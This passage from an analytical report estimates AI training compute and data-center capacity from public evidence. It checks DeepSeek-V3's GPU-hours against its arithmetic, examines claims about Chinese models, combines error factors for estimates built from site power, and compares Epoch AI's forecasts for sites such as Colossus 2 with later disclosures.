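3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second

That is 35% of the H800's peak at 16 bits. Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B give the same result.

| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
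| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Operations per GPU-second | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

DeepSeek needed about a twelfth of Meta's GPU-hours because its model needed about a twelfth of the arithmetic. The speed this implies for each chip, 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, is plausible. It is even a little low for a run that did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, because it is only 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak.

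The weak point in this test is the number of training tokens, which outsiders can't check. They can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model. If DeepSeek had really used 30 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 5.4 million GPU-hours, and outsiders couldn't have detected this from the calculation.

A much larger understatement is hard to believe. If DeepSeek had used 50,000 H800s for the same number of days and at the same speed per chip, it would have processed about 360 trillion tokens. That is ten times as many as Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, which have the highest token count in *UberWeb*'s comparison of open models.

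Hardware evidence could help in estimating DeepSeek's total chip fleet but would be of little help with the V3 training run. Patel and Nishball put the IT power of 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW. At that rate, 50,000 Hopper chips would draw up to 75 MW and would be visible from above if they were at one or two sites. The 2,048 chips of the V3 cluster would draw about 3 MW, well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most sites. Sales records could show how many Hopper chips DeepSeek bought or rented, and an order for 96 switches with 64 ports each would be consistent with a cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

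None of this would show how many hours the cluster spent on V3. An inspector would need the cluster's job records or a meter on its power supply to find that out. A meter that had run for two months could have recorded how long the slow rise and fall in power draw from V3's training steps lasted. But it would have missed any earlier attempt that DeepSeek made on other machines and then abandoned.

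### Newer claims from China

Similar questions came up in 2026 about DeepSeek's V4 model. According to a leaked transcript that Cunningham examines, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham thinks that these chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of V4's later-stage training, but that they don't show where DeepSeek pretrained the model. A chip count alone couldn't settle that for V3 either.

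The delivery company Meituan disclosed more about its LongCat 2.0 model, including the number of chips (more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators) and of tokens (more than 35 trillion). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 48 billion on average. Cunningham estimates the training compute as

6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

An analyst who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3.4 × 10^26, which is 33 times too high and above the 10^26 threshold, when the correct figure is below it.

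Meituan didn't name its chips, but it said each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. This rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 GB, and the newer 950 series, with at least 112 GB. Cunningham concludes that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 GB, or something comparable.

Meituan also didn't disclose how long the run took, so Cunningham estimated it by using the formula in reverse. With an allowance for failures and a utilisation of 30%, which Huawei reported for a smaller cluster, the run would take about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. That works out at about 7 × 10^13 useful operations per second per chip, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. The allowance for failures is a guess. Cunningham thinks the chips could have spent anywhere from 40% to 75% of the elapsed time on training, and that range alone changes the duration by a factor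 of almost two.

Meituan's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it from these numbers. An estimate based on a chip count also depends heavily on the assumed training time. Someone who knew only that there were 50,000 chips and assumed 90 days of training would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of 2.7.

For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, even the number of training tokens is unavailable. Cunningham uses LongCat's 35 trillion tokens instead and estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. He estimates that such a run would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days because utilisation and failures are so uncertain.

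### How the errors combine

Most analysts have neither a token count nor a developer's GPU-hours, so they start from the power of a site and guess how much of it one run used, and for how long. The error in each guess is easiest to express as a factor. An error factor of 2 means the true value has an 80% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate.

In the table, the factor for power is Epoch AI's own figure for its estimates of IT power. The other three are illustrative.

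| Source of error | 80% factor | Part of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 | 13% |
| Utilisation | 1.25 | 6% |
| Duration | 1.6 | 26% |
| Share of the site given to the run | 2 | 56% |

Multiplying the four factors gives 5.6, but that is too pessimistic, because it would take four large errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel. Since the formula multiplies its terms, their logarithms add, and the combined factor *F* follows from the squares of the logarithms:

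ln *F* = √(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.25 + ln² 1.6 + ln² 2) ≈ 0.93

so *F* is about 2.5. The last column of the table shows how much each square contributes to the sum.

Suppose a site has 150 MW of IT power, enough for about 100,000 H100s. The analyst assumes that a developer used half of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16 bits. Her central estimate is

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

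with an 80% range from 6.7 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 77% chance that the run exceeded 10^26 operations.

Better satellite pictures would hardly help her, because even knowing the site's power exactly would reduce the combined error only from a factor of 2.5 to 2.4. Narrowing the error in the share from a factor of 2 to 1.2 would reduce the combined error to a factor of 1.9, and also knowing the exact duration would reduce it to 1.6.

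The best evidence of the share is often commercial, such as a rental contract, a customer list or a statement by the developer, which can show that part of a site serves other companies or purposes. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, for example, reports that xAI rents more than half of its Colossus computing capacity to rivals, including the entire original site. Power measurements would be better still, because the size of the regular swings in power draw during training depends on how many chips are working in sync.

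Public databases can misidentify who used a cluster at a given time. A June 2026 table from Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus site as far back as September 2024, when xAI had just opened it to train its own models. The table evidently shows the current tenant for every date. Epoch AI's company-wide totals don't isolate a single training run, because they also include research and inference.

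The errors may also be correlated. A developer with a fixed amount of computation to do will finish sooner if it uses more of the site, so a large share would tend to go with a short run. A correlation of −0.5 between these two errors would lower the combined factor to 2.1. But a developer with very ambitious plans might use most of its site for many months, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise the factor to 3.0.

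### The largest sites and the largest runs

Past training runs suggest that the example's central guess of 50% is too high for the largest sites. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and compared the largest ones with the largest training runs. They calculated the peak performance each run needed by dividing its training compute by its duration and by a utilisation of 40%. The largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times that performance.

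The largest runs may have used more than the tenth of a site that the ratio implies. Pilz and colleagues rated each cluster at its fastest precision, so a run at 16 bits on H100s would have occupied twice that share. The largest cluster may also have belonged to a different company from the one that trained the largest model. Even so, a share between 10% and 20% looks at least as reasonable as 50%.

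If the analyst instead starts from a share of 20% with an error factor of 4, her central estimate for the 150 MW site drops to 6.8 × 10^25 operations and the combined error factor rises to 4.6. The probability that the run exceeded 10^26 operations falls from 77% to 37%, even though the evidence from the site is the same.

Cluster data are more useful for estimating how fast the largest runs can grow. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned clusters became about 3.0 times as powerful each year, while other research they cite shows training runs getting 1.4 times as long. Together these give

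3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2

which matches the observed growth in the compute of the largest runs, about 4.2-fold a year. A forecaster who expects runs to stop getting longer, perhaps because developers want to release models more often, should therefore expect slower growth even if construction continues at the same pace.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The largest cluster in such a dataset is therefore only the largest one publicly known.

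Later data show faster growth at the largest sites. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record for power has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt at the record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, so a forecast based on power alone would underestimate computing capacity by more each year.

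#### Capacity as an upper limit

A run can't use more chips than its site contains, so the site's capacity sets an upper limit on the run for any given duration. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.112 million H100e. If one run used all of them for 100 days, at 8 bits and 35% utilisation, it would perform

1.112 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.7 × 10^27 operations

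or about 13 times the training compute of Grok 4. But Epoch AI lists three users for the site, which are SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it merged with SpaceX), Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. A real run would therefore probably be much smaller.

The limit can also be too loose because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. But a company that connects several campuses can exceed the limit for any one of them, so a forecaster has to decide which sites could work together before applying the limit.

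The largest training run may soon be bigger, relative to the largest site, than past runs were. Epoch AI forecast that the largest run in late 2027 would use 2.5 million H100e if current trends continued. In its June 2026 table, Epoch AI expects the largest site to have only 2.0 million H100e in October 2027 and 3.5 million from mid-November. A run of 2.5 million would need more than the whole site in October, or about 70% of it a month later. If the largest run instead used 10% to 20% of the site, the share suggested by past runs, it would use between 350,000 and 700,000 of the 3.5 million.

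For the higher forecast to come true, developers would have to devote nearly a whole site to one training run or spread the run over several sites. Both are possible, but the trend in training compute alone doesn't justify assuming either.

### Forecasts and later evidence

Colossus 2 is one of the few sites where outside estimates can be compared with the company's own disclosure. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only 350 MW of cooling. By Epoch AI's usual formula, that is enough for about 170,000 GB200-class chips, less than a third of the 550,000 planned for the site.

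SpaceX later filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, a blog post about the filing, reports that the original Colossus and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 GW. Subtracting about 300 MW for the original site leaves about 700 MW for Colossus 2. Musk's claim in January was therefore almost certainly premature, and the satellite image was closer to the truth.

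Epoch AI's estimate of 560,000 H100e at Colossus 2 in April 2026 also fits the filing reasonably well. At the site's later ratio of power to computing capacity, that would take about 480 MW of IT power, or 570 to 670 MW with cooling and losses. Adding the original site gives between 870 and 970 MW. If the filing describes IT power or a later month, rather than total facility power in the spring, the agreement is partly coincidence.

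Forecasts of computing capacity are harder to check because companies rarely publish their capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. A year later, Epoch AI ranked it first, but with 1.112 million H100e, so the forecast was about a quarter too high.

Shorter forecasts did better on the whole. The table compares what Epoch AI expected in June 2026 with its estimates in late November.

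| Site | Expected in June, H100e | Estimated in late November, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 820,000 by late June | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 740,000 by mid-June | 769,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1.0 million by October | Less than 637,000 |

The first four forecasts look excellent, but several concerned buildings due to open within weeks, and Epoch AI both made the forecasts and judged their accuracy. If its cooling model overestimated a building in June, it would probably overestimate it again in November.

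Prometheus is the exception. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the site already had 760,000 H100e, more than any other data center at the time. By late November it was no longer among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed that many chips from a new site in six months, so Epoch AI probably lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counts. A forecaster who had used the June figure as an upper limit for Meta's next training run would have set the limit too high, even though the site was already operating.
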